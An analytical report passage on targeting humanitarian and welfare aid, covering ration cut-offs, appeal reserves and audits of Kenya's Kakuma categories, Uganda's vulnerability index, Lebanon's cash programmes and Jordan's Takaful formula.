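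In WFP's online summary of *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, Dunsch reports that combining methods selects more vulnerable households, and the country office has already piloted the idea. The families that several methods would have kept on aid had fewer assets and less schooling, and their food security suffered more when aid ended. But no arm of the trial used a combined ranking, so this result is still a simulation.

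A simple vote would also favour the PMTs, because three of the four methods are PMTs trained on the same survey and they often make the same mistakes. If WFP had ranked households by the number of methods that selected them, the 7,753 that all three PMTs chose but the categorical score rejected would all have kept their food, while the 8,219 that only the categorical score chose would have lost it. Agreement between methods is better evidence when they use different information, as a PMT and a list from neighbours who know the families would.

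By June 2024, WFP had reversed its decision in fewer than 1% of the appeals, and it later granted another 2%. Any evidence of mistakes in the other 97% did not change who received food.

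## Setting the cut-off and hearing appeals

A ranking takes effect only when an agency decides where on the list aid will stop. That cut-off turns small differences in score into large differences in what families eat. It also determines whether any food is left for families who can show that their score was wrong. Both problems arose in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp in August 2025, when aid based on four categories of household replaced equal rations and about a third of residents lost all their food aid.

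### All or nothing

Suppose an agency scores households from 0 (neediest) to 100 and gives a full ration to every household below 50. A family that scores 49 gets a full ration, while its neighbours, who score 51, get nothing. If the errors in the two scores are independent and usually around 10 points, the chance that the family with 49 is needier is only about 56%. In the earlier example of two people and 10 units of aid, an agency had to be right about 65% of the time before choosing one person was better than sharing.

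The cut-off can also leave a poorer family better off than a slightly richer one that gets no aid. If the family that qualifies lives on $50 per person a month and the other on $52, a monthly ration worth $15 per person leaves the poorer family $13 per person ahead.

A graded ration avoids the sudden drop. The agency could give full rations up to a score of 40, nothing from 60, and in between

ration = 100% × (60 − *score*) / 20

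The family with 49 would then get 55% of a ration and its neighbours would get 45%. A smooth scale like this works for mobile money, but staff handing out rice and oil need a few standard sizes, so agencies usually set rations in steps. The table shows three ways to divide 4,000 full rations among 10,000 households.

| Design | Who gets what | Ration lost if a household is placed one step too high |
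|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 4,000 get 100%, 6,000 get nothing | 100% |
| Two steps | 2,000 get 100%, 4,000 get 50%, 4,000 get nothing | 50% |
| Equal rations | 10,000 get 40% | none |

Stepped rations create more boundaries, so more families fall close to one, but each mistake changes a family's ration by less. They also spread the food more thinly. Half a ration is below the 70% minimum in WFP's guidance, which applies unless the family can provide the rest.

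An agency can also keep a single cut-off and look more closely at the households around it. Suppose it visits the 1,000 households ranked from 3,501st to 4,500th, who are competing for the last 500 places. Half of them are among the 4,000 neediest, but their scores don't show which half, so filling the places by rank would give about 250 of them to the right households. If visitors judged need correctly three times out of four, 375 places would go to the right households. At $25 a visit, the price in Lebanon, the visits would cost $200 for each extra needy household reached.

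This does nothing for a destitute family that the formula ranked 8,000th, because nobody visits it. That family has to appeal.

### Holding places back

Suppose the agency fills all 4,000 places on the first day. Using its score, it has selected 2,800 of the 4,000 neediest households, an exclusion error of 30%, so the other 1,200 are among the 6,000 it rejected. If half of those 1,200 appeal and prove their case, the agency has 600 justified appeals and no places left. It can stop giving food to families already on the list, who will then appeal too, or it can refuse food to households whose appeals were justified.

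If the agency fills only 3,800 places and holds back 200, it passes over 200 households just inside the cut-off. About half of these are among the neediest, because the score is a poor guide to need near the cut-off. The agency therefore loses 100 needy households and gains 200 whose need a reviewer has confirmed, which raises the number of needy households it reaches from 2,800 to 2,900.

A reserve for appeals improves the list whenever successful appeals are more likely to be right than scores near the cut-off. If reviewers were so careless that only half the appeals they approved were justified, the agency would gain nothing from the reserve.

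Two hundred places are too few for 600 justified appeals, so this agency would need a larger reserve or a rule for choosing among them. It should also set a date for giving unused places to the next families in line, so that food isn't held back while they wait. If 1% of recipients leave each month, that also opens 40 places without anyone losing a ration.

### Four categories in Kakuma

Kakuma refugee camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement house about 300,000 refugees in a dry part of northern Kenya where farming is difficult and paid work is scarce. Everyone there used to receive the same ration. The World Food Programme (WFP) cut it from 60% of a minimum food basket in January 2025 to 32% in June and July, the lowest level it had ever provided to refugees in Kenya. It also suspended cash payments in June. The United States had supplied about 70% of WFP's budget for the camp, according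 to D+C, a development magazine.

In August a system called Differentiated Assistance replaced the equal ration in Kakuma, Kalobeyei and Dadaab. Kenya's Department of Refugee Services led the change, with WFP and UNHCR. The table shows what share of the food basket each category has received since then.

| Category | August 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: highly vulnerable | 40% | 60% | 80% |
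| 2: limited ability to meet basic needs | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3: partially self-reliant | nothing | 20% | 20% |
| 4: self-reliant | nothing | nothing | nothing |

In August the top ration was worth about $8 per person a month. WFP (2025) reports that it fed 512,887 people across the three sites that month, 69% of their population. In June it had fed 710,543.

Households in category 3 are only partially self-reliant, so by definition they need some help. The agencies cut them off because money was short, regardless of how good the data was. Correcting a family's record could therefore help only if it moved the family to category 2.

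The agencies abandoned equal rations for several reasons. Edward Chebari, Kakuma's camp manager, said that donors required aid to follow need, according to Daily Nation's *Refugees in Kakuma document hunger, survival as aid cuts bite*. Mercy Juma of WFP said that categories let the agency direct scarce food to groups such as young children, disabled people and new arrivals. But an earlier WFP release shows that the move towards needs-based aid began before the 2025 cuts. The government and the agencies also wanted refugees to rely less on aid under the Shirika Plan, Kenya's policy of turning the camps into settlements where refugees and Kenyans share services.

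Saving money and building self-reliance call for different cut-offs. A family starting a small business needs support until the business can feed the family, but a budget can run out long before then. In its June brief, WFP said that people in categories 3 and 4 might receive livelihood help instead of food. Refugee leaders said that by early October these people had received no additional training. In November, WFP launched a year-long enterprise project for 1,600 partially self-reliant households.

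### How registry data produced the categories

The data came from the Enhanced Single Registry, the Kenyan government's database for welfare programmes. With help from WFP, UNHCR and the International Labour Organization, officials added refugees to it and recorded their demographic and socioeconomic details. WFP and UNHCR then used the data to "refine" the household categories, according to a June brief from WFP (2025).

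Only part of the method is public. WFP's briefs name the data and define the four categories, but they give no criteria, weights or thresholds. The agencies clearly sorted households in bulk using recorded traits, before hearing individual cases. A computer may have added up points, or staff may have applied a checklist. Nothing in the briefs suggests machine learning was used. The evidence is enough to call this data-driven categorisation, but not enough to call it a decision by AI.

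WFP's own figures raise doubts about how complete the data were. WFP reported 828,331 refugees in the registry in its May brief, 510,885 in its June brief, and 739,000 in its annual report. The June figure is exactly five times the number of households, so it looks like an estimate rather than a count. If it is roughly right, the agencies had no registry data for more than 200,000 people in the camps when they set the categories.

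In *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees*, MacDonald (2025) drew on 18 interviews with refugee leaders in September and October. Many households in category 3 had declined the earlier assessment because they feared it would force them to become Kenyan citizens. If the agencies treated missing answers as a sign that a household could support itself, these families lost their food aid because they distrusted a survey. The interviews don't establish that this happened, but WFP was concerned enough about errors, especially in category 3, to begin a new verification survey by early October, in which more people reportedly took part.

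WFP also helped the government remove 28,000 inaccurate records, including duplicates and records with incomplete biometrics. An incomplete fingerprint record may belong to a real refugee, so the total doesn't show how many false claims the agencies stopped.

### Protests, complaints and a partial reversal

The agencies planned to announce the categories in July. On 28 July, demonstrations in Kalobeyei turned violent. Chebari said five people were injured in the protests and food storage tents were damaged. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets. *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, published by allAfrica and drawing on researchers with nine years' experience in Kakuma, reports that police killed at least two people. Yahya, a refugee and postgraduate student who lives in the camp, describes an unconfirmed number of deaths, the burning of a food distribution centre and a curfew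 that lasted for weeks.

People had grievances besides the categories, since rations had already fallen to 32% and cash had stopped. Refugee leaders told MacDonald that a heavy police presence later deterred further protests, so the calm in September is weak evidence that people had accepted the system.

Families who disagreed with their category could go to the Joint Recourse Mechanism, which WFP, UNHCR and the Department of Refugee Services jointly ran. It received more than 12,000 complaints, about one for every nine to twelve households in the registry. In WFP's Lebanese trial, 52% of families who lost food appealed. The lower rate in Kenya may partly reflect how many households kept some aid and how hard it was to complain.

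WFP provided help desks, a free hotline, email and text messages, and 79% of people it surveyed knew how to contact it. But only half felt adequately informed about its programmes, and many blamed language barriers or poor literacy. Disabled people submitted fewer than 1% of the cases in WFP's general feedback system. Yahya, who was himself affected by the categories, found it difficult to file a complaint and said the appeal process was inaccessible and had no time limits.

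Some complaints succeeded, and WFP planned an extra food distribution in September for households that the mechanism had moved to a higher category, so a few families may have waited less than two months. WFP didn't report in its briefs how many households changed category or how long the others waited. It did report closing 99% of the 19,654 cases in its general feedback system, but staff can close a case without correcting anything.

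Some families could not wait even a few weeks. Fiola, 21, belonged to a household of 11 that was in category 3 although it had no stable income. In a TikTok interview that the Daily Nation reported in August, she said they had sold their belongings to pay for the bus and that she was going back to South Sudan because of hunger, not because it was safe.

At the end of September, new donations allowed WFP to give category 3 a monthly cash payment of about $4 per person, intended to cover 20% of the food basket. Category 4 still received nothing. Refugee leaders said fewer people left the camp after the change, though many of those who had already gone had sold their homes and were unlikely to return. By moving the cut-off, WFP helped every family wrongly placed in category 3 without having to identify them.

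Rations rose again in 2026. WFP's *Kenya country strategic plan, revision [3]* (2026) set the 80% and 60% rations for April to September, and in a February brief, WFP (2026) warned that keeping them beyond September would require more funding. Under WFP's *Kenya country strategic plan, revision [2]* (2025), the standard rations for 2026 and 2027 are 60%, 40% and 20%. If money falls short, WFP will protect categories 1 and 2, so category 3 could lose all its rations again.

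In April 2026 the programme helped 547,368 refugees, according to a May brief from WFP (2026). That is about 95,000 fewer than the annual report gave for the new system in 2025, and the brief doesn't explain the difference. The agencies are also developing common measures of progress towards self-reliance that would trigger a change of category. These should work in both directions, so that a family whose shop fails regains its ration as quickly as it would lose it if the shop succeeded.

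### The case for equal rations

Researchers writing in allAfrica object to ranking refugees at all in a place like Kakuma. They argue that almost everyone there is poor and better-off families are expected to share, so giving a ration to a family that could manage without it wastes little. But cutting off a family that needs the ration may threaten lives. Accurate targeting also costs money and is hard to maintain when people live on casual work and unpredictable remittances.

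A simple calculation shows what follows if they are right about the costs. Let *p* be the chance that a household can't manage without aid, and suppose that wrongly excluding a household does *k* times as much harm as wrongly including one. The expected harm is *kp* if the agency cuts the household off and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Cutting it off is better only when

*kp* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1 / (1 + *k*)

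If wrongly excluding a household is nine times as bad as wrongly including one, an agency should cut off only households with less than a 10% chance of needing aid. If the budget can't cover full rations for the rest, then by the same calculation it is better to give them all smaller rations than to give some of them none.

The researchers say that misclassification was widespread. They base this on interviews, which can reveal serious mistakes but can't measure how common they were. Louise, for example, was in category 3 even though she was a jobless single mother of young children, and the researchers list single mothers among the people in category 1. Either her record was wrong or being a single mother was not enough to put her in category 1.

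WFP's own figures allow a rough check. According to its annual report, 82% of refugee households were fully dependent on humanitarian aid. In August, 31% of people in the camps received no food. Even if the agencies had cut off all of the 18% of households that were not fully dependent, about 42% of the people cut off (13 of the 31 percentage points) would still have been fully dependent. This estimate treats the share of households as a share of people, and the survey may have taken place in a different month, but a share anywhere near 42% is far above the 10% limit in the example.

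Equal rations would have left the most vulnerable families with less food. These families received 40% of the basket in August. If WFP had divided that month's food equally among everyone in the camps, each person would have received between 14% and 28%, depending on how many households were in category 1. Hunger also varied within the camps. Early in 2026, 186,500 refugees were in IPC phase 4 and 243,000 were in phase 3. The other 40% of the population was below the crisis level, although aid had helped to keep some of them there.

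Sharing makes inclusion errors less harmful, as the researchers say, but it also reduces the harm from exclusion errors, because families cut off from aid can turn to their neighbours. Refugee leaders told MacDonald that people in categories 1 and 2 were feeding people in categories 3 and 4, which prevented immediate starvation but left the most vulnerable with less.

None of the refugees the researchers interviewed supported the categories, even those in category 1, whose food ration had risen from 32% to 40%. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," said Amina, a single mother of two. The interviewees were not a random sample, but opposition from people who gained from the categories is hard to dismiss as self-interest.

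On balance, the researchers' objection is strong against the August design, which gave households in category 3 nothing, but weaker against the later design, which still gives something to households wrongly placed in that category.

WFP has continued to use single cut-offs elsewhere. In November 2026 it announced plans to give 35,000 of the more than 65,000 refugees in Malawi's Dzaleka camp $8 a month each, enough to cover half of their food needs, according to allAfrica's *Funding Shortages Force WFP to Prioritise Food Assistance for Refugees in Malawi* (2026). A vulnerability assessment determines who stays on the list. Splitting the same money equally among all the refugees would give each about $4.30 a month, or 27% of food needs.

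### Uganda's secret index

Uganda's system was more clearly algorithmic than Kenya's. Uganda hosts about 1.7 million refugees. By July 2023, the government, WFP and UNHCR had used a weighted index of 13 indicators to put each household in one of three categories. SSHAP, a platform for social science research on emergencies, studied the results through eight months of fieldwork and interviews with South Sudanese refugees in two settlements.

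| Category | Share of refugees | Ration |
|---|---|---|
| 1: most vulnerable | 13.4% | 60% |
| 2: moderately vulnerable | 82.2% | 30% |
| 3: least vulnerable | 4.4% | nothing |

The average ration was therefore about 33%. For the 82% of refugees in category 2, sorting changed the ration by only three percentage points compared with equal shares. It doubled the ration for a small group at the top and removed it for a smaller group at the bottom, so the errors that mattered most were at those two boundaries.

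Funding determined the upper boundary. The agencies had planned to put 25% of households in category 1, but a shortage of funds reduced this to 13.4% and excluded several types of highly vulnerable household. Whether a household was labelled "most vulnerable" therefore depended partly on the budget. An earlier assessment had found that 91% of refugee households were highly vulnerable economically.

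The index included family structure and child protection problems but left out key nutrition indicators and treatment for HIV or tuberculosis. The agencies kept its details secret, partly because they expected refugees to lie. Even charity staff in the settlements didn't know how the index worked. The data came from very short interviews in crowded places, and many refugees learned their category only when they arrived to collect food.

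The appeal process began four months after the new rations. In Palabek settlement, aid workers who supported appeals reported that about 2,000 households had filed appeals that seemed valid, and that four had succeeded. Nobody independently checked the 2,000, so the true number of errors could be lower. But a success rate of 0.2% among cases that the agencies' own partners considered valid suggests that the process wasn't working. According to SSHAP's sources, one reason was that there was no money to correct the mistake for some households known to be in the wrong category.

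### Refusals without reasons in Lebanon

Applicants to most cash programmes in Lebanon learn by text message whether they have been accepted, but not why. *Transparency and Accountability from the Bottom-Up* (Rodgers and Saghir, 2025) draws on interviews and focus groups with recipients and people who had been refused. In 8 of 12 focus groups, participants thought that selection depended largely on luck. Several people had called hotlines that nobody answered.

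Without an explanation, people guessed at the rule from the questions. A woman who had inherited her house objected that owning it didn't make her family less poor. A man who was asked about tiles and furniture wondered whether a furnished house meant going without food. Both probably understood roughly how a proxy means test (PMT) works, and an agency could have used their reasonable objections to check its formula.

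Rodgers and Saghir caution that such complaints don't prove the targeting was inaccurate, because people can misjudge their neighbours' needs. But secrecy can do harm even when the targeting is accurate. Three Syrians with disabilities did not apply for Lebanon's disability allowance because they had heard, wrongly, that their nationality barred them from it.

de Soye and Saghir (2026), in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting*, report that the obscurity of the PMT was the main source of misinformation about cash aid, ahead of false rumours on social media. They also point out that about 90% of refugee households counted as severely vulnerable, so the formula struggled to distinguish meaningfully between them. A clear explanation would not have fixed that. An honest letter to many of the rejected families would have had to say that they were as poor as some of the families chosen, and that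 the money had run out.

### What an appeal needs to work

To appeal, an applicant first needs a reason specific enough to dispute. If the agency says "Our record shows two working adults and a shop," the family can reply that the shop closed in June, but it has no way to answer "Your household is less vulnerable." An agency worried about gaming can show each family the facts in its own record and keep the weights private. This reveals much less than publishing the formula and still lets families catch the simplest mistakes. The agency should also say when it turned a family down because of the budget, so that families don't spend weeks gathering documents that can't help them.

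The family must then be able to correct those facts. One Lebanese woman had separated from her husband, but the register still listed him as head of the household, so any aid would have gone to him. A clerk with authority to change the record could have solved her problem, but a better formula could not. Families must also be able to make corrections between surveys, because people lose jobs and fall ill at any time of year.

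Appeals need a deadline because families go hungry while they wait. A family in Uganda wrongly placed in category 2 received 30% of a ration instead of 60%, so it lost more than a full month's ration in the four months before appeals opened. An agency could promise a decision within 30 days and move the family up one category if it misses the deadline. Because rations are graded, this costs little even if the appeal later fails.

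Finally, before the first complaint arrives, somebody has to set aside money to correct mistakes. Suppose a third of the 12,000 complaints in Kenya were justified, each from a family of five that should have received category 2's August ration, worth $4 a person, but got nothing. Correcting all 4,000 cases would have cost $80,000 a month before delivery costs, or just under $1 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $137 million WFP had received by August for its 2025 work in Kenya.

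## Auditing a system already in use

An appeal can correct one family's record, but only if the family complains. To find out whether a system misjudges thousands of families in the same way, an auditor has to check its rules, data and results while it is running. Outsiders usually start with the people the system has ranked, as Human Rights Watch did when it investigated Takaful, a cash programme in Jordan. Insiders usually start with staff and internal documents, as WFP did in its 2026 evaluation of how it selects recipients. Neither audit produced an error rate, because Human Rights Watch had no access to the data it needed and WFP had mostly not collected such data.

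### How Takaful chooses households

Takaful (Arabic for "solidarity") is a national anti-poverty programme in Jordan rather than emergency relief, but it ranks households with a proxy means test (PMT), as many aid agencies do. The National Aid Fund, Jordan's welfare agency, launched it in 2019 with help from the World Bank and expanded it during the pandemic under a Bank-financed project worth about $1 billion. It is now officially called the Unified Cash Transfer programme.

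Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes a two-stage selection. The Fund first checks that the applicant is a Jordanian citizen, that the head of the household does not work for the government or the army, and that the family lives below the official poverty line. Families who already receive another benefit from the Fund usually can't apply. An algorithm then ranks the remaining households using 57 indicators of their spending, income, housing, health, education, property, size and location. The Fund enrols the poorest first until it has filled every place. It tells the others that they are "not among the poorest". In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

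Most of the data comes from the National Unified Registry, which connects the records of 37 government agencies, including those that register vehicles, license businesses and pay pensions. The Fund says the registry fills in 80% of the application form. Applicants supply the rest, such as informal earnings, and staff check some answers through home visits.

The ranking rule itself appears in a later study of the programme's effects by Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*:

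*X* = max(*imputed income*, *reported income*) / *household size*

Imputed income is the amount the formula predicts. Reported income comes from the applicant or from tax records. The Fund uses whichever is higher. In 2022 it set the cut-off at 119.2 dinars (about $168) per person a month.

Using the higher of the two income estimates makes it harder to hide income, but it also makes families look richer than they are. Suppose a family's true income is 100 dinars per person, and each estimate is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If the errors are independent, both estimates will be 80 only one time in four. With a cut-off between 80 and 120, the family will therefore fail to qualify three times out of four, compared with half the time using either estimate alone.

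### The faults applicants described

Applicants have to declare their income and living expenses. Several told Human Rights Watch that the online form rejected anyone whose expenses exceeded their income, and a Fund employee in the south said the same. The Fund's leaders replied that expenses could exceed income by about 20%. They had set this limit after finding applicants who declared high expenses and no income.

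Under either version, a family living on credit cannot answer honestly. Abdelhameed, a father of two, earned 250 dinars a month in an Amman coffee shop and spent about 460, sometimes with help from siblings abroad. The Fund's version would have let him declare at most about 300. He got his application through by understating his expenses.

Others inflated their income, which is riskier because the ranking uses reported income whenever it is the higher figure. A man in Zarqa who had lost his job declared 300 dinars a month that he did not earn. He had a wife and four children, so this came to 50 dinars per person, which would not by itself have excluded him under the 2022 rule. A childless couple who did the same would have scored at least 150 and been excluded.

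Similarly, according to Janz and Nimeh, the system automatically assigns households with no recorded income a reported income of 220 dinars. A couple would then score at least 110 and could still qualify, but a person living alone would score at least 220 and could not qualify, however poor they were.

A car less than five years old disqualifies a household, and an older one counts against it. Five people told Human Rights Watch they thought owning a car had contributed to their rejection, although they needed it for work or to carry water and firewood. A business with capital of 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more also disqualifies its owner. But a shop's capital is a poor guide to whether it makes money. One tailor in Amman, who believed he had lost his support because of his shop, had borrowed 12,000 dinars to pay the shop's bills and his own.

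The formula treats high water and electricity use as a sign of wealth. Yet nearly everyone Human Rights Watch asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. Poor families often live in badly insulated flats and keep old appliances because they can't afford to replace them. The indicator may still be right on average, since analysts fitted the formula to a survey of what households spent. In that case, it would improve the overall ranking but still misjudge families in badly insulated flats.

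The clearest fault is that the Fund counts only Jordanian members when it calculates household size. Jordanian men can pass their citizenship to a foreign wife and to their children, but Jordanian women married to foreigners generally can't. Fatima lived in East Amman with her Egyptian husband and four children on a family income of 300 dinars a month. That is 50 dinars per person, well below the cut-off, but the Fund treated her as a household of one with an income of 300. The registry recorded her family's nationality correctly, and the rule excluded the other five members, so better data would not have helped her.

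The interviews also revealed costs that no benefits database would record. Misha'al, who lives in Dhiban, paid 5 dinars for a bus trip and help with his application. He then paid 3.5 dinars in fees to withdraw a 101-dinar payment.

### What the weights reveal

The Fund refused to give Human Rights Watch its full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing". Human Rights Watch therefore showed the government's technical description to two researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The description mentioned ten layers of poor households, each with 100 sub-layers. One researcher, Alex Hanna, said it sounded like a neural network but that nobody could tell from the text what kind of algorithm it was.

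In 2025 Janz and Nimeh, who had worked with the Fund, published the formula. It is a regression with 44 weighted terms, fitted to a household survey from 2017–18. The Fund's 57 indicators may belong to another version of the formula, or the Fund may have counted differently.

The next table shows how much some of these weights change a household's predicted spending. The size of the weights suggests that the formula predicts the logarithm of spending and uses the logarithm of utility bills, so the calculation assumes both. For a ten-year-old car, for example, the weights add up to 0.4368 + 0.27 − 0.0307 × 10 + 0.0004 × 10² ≈ 0.44, which multiplies predicted spending by *e*^0.44 ≈ 1.55.

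| Trait | Change in predicted spending |
|---|---|
| One private car, 10 years old | +55% |
| One private car, 20 years old | +29% |
| One private car, 40 years old | +13% |
| One cargo vehicle, taxi or bus | +20% |
| Water and electricity bills twice as high | +11% |
| Owning residential or commercial property | +2% |
| Household headed by a widow instead of a man | +7% |
| Living in rural Tafilah instead of urban Amman | −25% |

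An auditor with these numbers can check whether a particular asset disqualified an applicant, which applicants themselves could only suspect. In Burbaita, a poor village in Tafilah, the owner of a 40-year-old car had failed to qualify. If the registry listed it as a private car, it raised his predicted spending by about 13%. In that case, the car disqualified him only if his score, with the car counted, was between 119.2 and about 134 dinars. With a lower score he would have qualified despite the car, and with a higher one he would have failed even without it.

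A vegetable seller in Amman said the Fund had rejected him because he had inherited a house. Property adds only 2% to the prediction, so if the house was the reason, it probably triggered one of the programme's filters, which disqualify a household regardless of its score. The Fund told Human Rights Watch that only newer cars and larger businesses led to automatic disqualification, but Janz and Nimeh list eleven filters, including ones for owning two or more vehicles, employing a maid and belonging to a professional union.

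The weights also contradict what the Fund said about women. It told Human Rights Watch that a household headed by a woman was more likely to qualify than an otherwise identical one headed by a man. Human Rights Watch accepted this and cited it as an example of a weight that reflected real hardship. In the printed formula, a female head raises predicted spending whether she is married, widowed, divorced or single, which makes her household less likely to qualify. The Fund may have been describing a different version of the formula, or it may have been thinking of averages, since households headed by women often have fewer working-age men, which lowers the prediction. Human Rights Watch could have raised the discrepancy if it had seen the weights.

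In Janz and Nimeh's main sample of 205,665 applicant households, about 3% of those headed by women received the transfer, compared with 25% of those headed by men. This gap doesn't prove discrimination, because many of the poorest households headed by women were in a separate programme that the sample leaves out, and small households of any kind tended to have higher predicted incomes per person. But a gap this wide calls for a survey of the women who were rejected.

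The risk of gaming justifies keeping the weights from the public, but not from auditors, who can see them in confidence. Secrecy did not prevent gaming in Burbaita, where one activist had six or seven cars registered in his name as a favour to neighbours who needed both a car and the benefit.

### Why the investigation gives no error rate

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023. Thirty-six were with people who had applied for Takaful, and nine were with people who had applied for help but did not say which programme. The others included shop owners, charity workers and officials. Researchers also analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups, 50 of which came from people who had lost the benefit.

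This is a good way to discover how a rule goes wrong. Fatima's case is enough to show what happens when the Fund ignores foreign relatives, especially since the Fund confirmed the rule. But such accounts, like the interviews in Kakuma, can't show how common each fault is. People who have lost a benefit are more likely to post about it than people who still have it, and Human Rights Watch acknowledged that its Facebook analysis was not statistically representative. Human Rights Watch also didn't measure whether the people the Fund rejected were poorer than those it accepted.

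Other available figures don't isolate the ranking's errors. The International Labour Organization found that Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of people officially classified as poor, but that figure also reflects a shortage of places. The national poverty rate reported for early 2022 was 24.1%. If that share of households is poor, helping 10% of households could reach at most 41% of poor households, even with a flawless ranking.

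Janz and Nimeh report that 2.5% of the households ranked as eligible received no transfer, while 1.3% of those ranked as ineligible received one. They calculated these percentages after removing about 50,000 households that had been excluded by filters or for other reasons. The percentages measure how closely the Fund followed its own ranking among the remaining households. Both would be zero if an agency followed its formula perfectly, even if the formula was bad.

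In a fact sheet, the World Bank estimates that the programme reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021 and had more impact per dinar than anything else in Jordan's budget. These average effects are a strong argument for funding the programme, but a programme can achieve them and still miss many of the poorest families.

### The replies and the case for universal benefits

The Fund told Human Rights Watch that about a quarter of Takaful's recipients owned cars, and that water and electricity use was only a small part of one indicator. It said that families with foreign members could turn to the Zakat Fund, an Islamic charity programme, though that programme helps few people and usually pays little. The World Bank replied that technology could make aid easier to deliver but could not replace contact between institutions and people.

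The World Bank goes further in its fact sheet, saying that calculating scores automatically makes the process transparent and objective, and that applicants can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion. When Fatima appealed online, however, the Fund upheld its decision without explaining it. If applicants can now see their scores, that is an improvement. But automation by itself only ensures that the Fund applies the same rules to everyone, including the one that counted Fatima's family as one person.

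Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop using the formula and pay benefits to everyone in certain groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. The state would still have to check people's identity and age, but it would no longer need to estimate their income. Development Pathways, a consultancy, estimated that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars ($395 million) in the first year, or less than 1% of Jordan's economic output, rising to slightly above 2% of output by 2035. The Bank says it also supports universal social protection, but as a goal to reach gradually, depending on what each country can afford.

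The first-year cost is close to the 240 million dinars that the Fund's cash programme received in 2023. That money would pay for only small benefits, or cover only narrow age bands, if it were spread over everyone in these groups, rich and poor. A destitute working-age couple with no children or disability would get nothing. Universal benefits might not help Fatima's children either, since the government could also limit a child benefit to citizens.

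Human Rights Watch's evidence therefore supports changing particular rules more strongly than abolishing the formula. The Fund could count foreign husbands and children without changing the rest of its system. To choose between a formula and universal benefits, the government would need to know how many poor families each would miss on the same budget, which requires the missing error rate.

### What happened to the promised revision

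The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that it was working with the Fund to refine the algorithm and expected to publish an evaluation in July 2023. WTOP's *Rights group* (2023) reported that Jordan and the Bank also planned to release a revised formula that month.

A year later, in the summer of 2024, Janz and Nimeh described work still under way to update the formula with newer household data. They cite no published evaluation of it. They recommend that the programme select people by ranking households on imputed income alone, instead of the higher of two figures, and that it apply fewer extra filters.

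In October 2024 the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) called the programme a "shining example". The Bank followed this with $400 million for wider reforms, described in its *Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program (RSSP)* (2025). It had disbursed $111 million of this by January 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*. The government expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026, after missing a deadline at the end of 2025, according to the same article. Jordan's national strategy for 2025 to 2033 also aims to improve targeting, according to Ammon News' *PM launches National Social Protection Strategy 2025-2033*.

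Jordan and the Bank have kept investing in the system that Human Rights Watch criticised. Neither the Bank's fact sheet nor Janz and Nimeh's study gives the share of poor households that the formula misses.

### WFP's evaluation from within

Unlike Human Rights Watch, WFP's evaluators had access to the agency's staff and internal documents. They covered the period from January 2019 to May 2025, held 301 interviews and focus groups with 423 participants, and surveyed 91 employees from 52 country offices. They also studied seven countries in detail: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jordan, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, South Sudan and, remotely, the Dominican Republic and Haiti.

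Their central finding was that WFP does not systematically collect data on inclusion and exclusion errors. Earlier audits and reviews had identified the same problem. In six of the seven countries, monitoring could not have revealed how many hungry people the agency had missed. Staff in Haiti asked people whether they thought the right families were on the list, and staff in Nigeria asked whether people knew the selection criteria. Only the Jordan office, whose work is separate from Takaful, compared the food security of samples of recipients and non-recipients.

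Like the comparisons in Lebanon, this one includes the effect of the aid itself. Suppose recipients start with an average diet score of 35 and non-recipients with 45, and the aid raises recipients' scores by 10 points. A later survey would find both groups at 45, so an office that had chosen the hungriest families would seem to have chosen at random. To avoid this, the office needs scores from before the aid began or an experiment like the Lebanese one, which few offices could run.

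Despite the missing data, the evaluators concluded that the methods in the countries they examined were largely appropriate for reaching the most vulnerable people. That conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of those they consulted. Most staff thought their own office's approach suited its context completely or mostly. Staff know local conditions well, but they rarely meet the families who never made the list. The evaluators also attributed most criticism to people not knowing how WFP worked. Because WFP still restricts information about how it selects people in several places, nobody can tell how many of these critics would change their minds if they knew more.

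The evaluators were more convincing on matters that insiders could see directly. For example, a rejected family could only have guessed that its office had kept little or no money for valid appeals. The evaluators also found that WFP was about to lose some of the people who could fix these problems. It planned to abolish several targeting adviser posts at its headquarters in 2026 and to close the targeting hub it ran with UNHCR. The advisers and the hub had helped country offices design and check their selection methods.

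### What WFP's management agreed to do

Management accepted 12 of the evaluation's 13 detailed recommendations and part of the other. Its plans appear in the World Food Programme's *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026).

The evaluators asked WFP to require country offices to monitor inclusion and exclusion errors, ideally by surveying both recipients and non-recipients. The minimum they would accept was standard questions in post-distribution surveys and an analysis of complaints. Management agreed and promised a technical guidance note and a plan for correcting problems by September 2026. But post-distribution surveys usually cover only people who received aid, so they can reveal recipients who should not have qualified but can't measure exclusion error. An office could therefore meet the minimum without learning how many hungry families it had left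 out.

The partial agreement concerned appeals. The evaluators wanted offices to turn their complaint hotlines into working appeal processes and to keep some room to change the lists. The World Food Programme replied, fairly, that a hotline can receive appeals and pass them on, but a targeting unit has to decide them. Management promised a standard procedure for appeals by June 2026, along with guidance on leaving enough room in the plans for successful ones. It did not say how many places an office should hold back, so an office under pressure can easily hold back none.

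Management agreed to maintain "adequate technical capacity" in 2026, with targeting officers in Rome and the regional offices. It did not specify the number of posts or commit to staffing beyond that year. It also plans to track the percentage of country offices that meet a minimum budget for assessment, monitoring and evaluation, which should show whether management keeps its promise.

Management also accepted advice to tolerate higher error rates early in an emergency and improve accuracy over time. This is sensible when people need food within days. But an office that doesn't measure its errors can't know whether they are within the level it decided to tolerate, or falling.

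### What an auditor must be able to see

An auditor needs five kinds of evidence to judge a system that ranks people for aid. The table shows how much of this evidence each of the two audits had.

| Evidence | Human Rights Watch on Takaful | WFP's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
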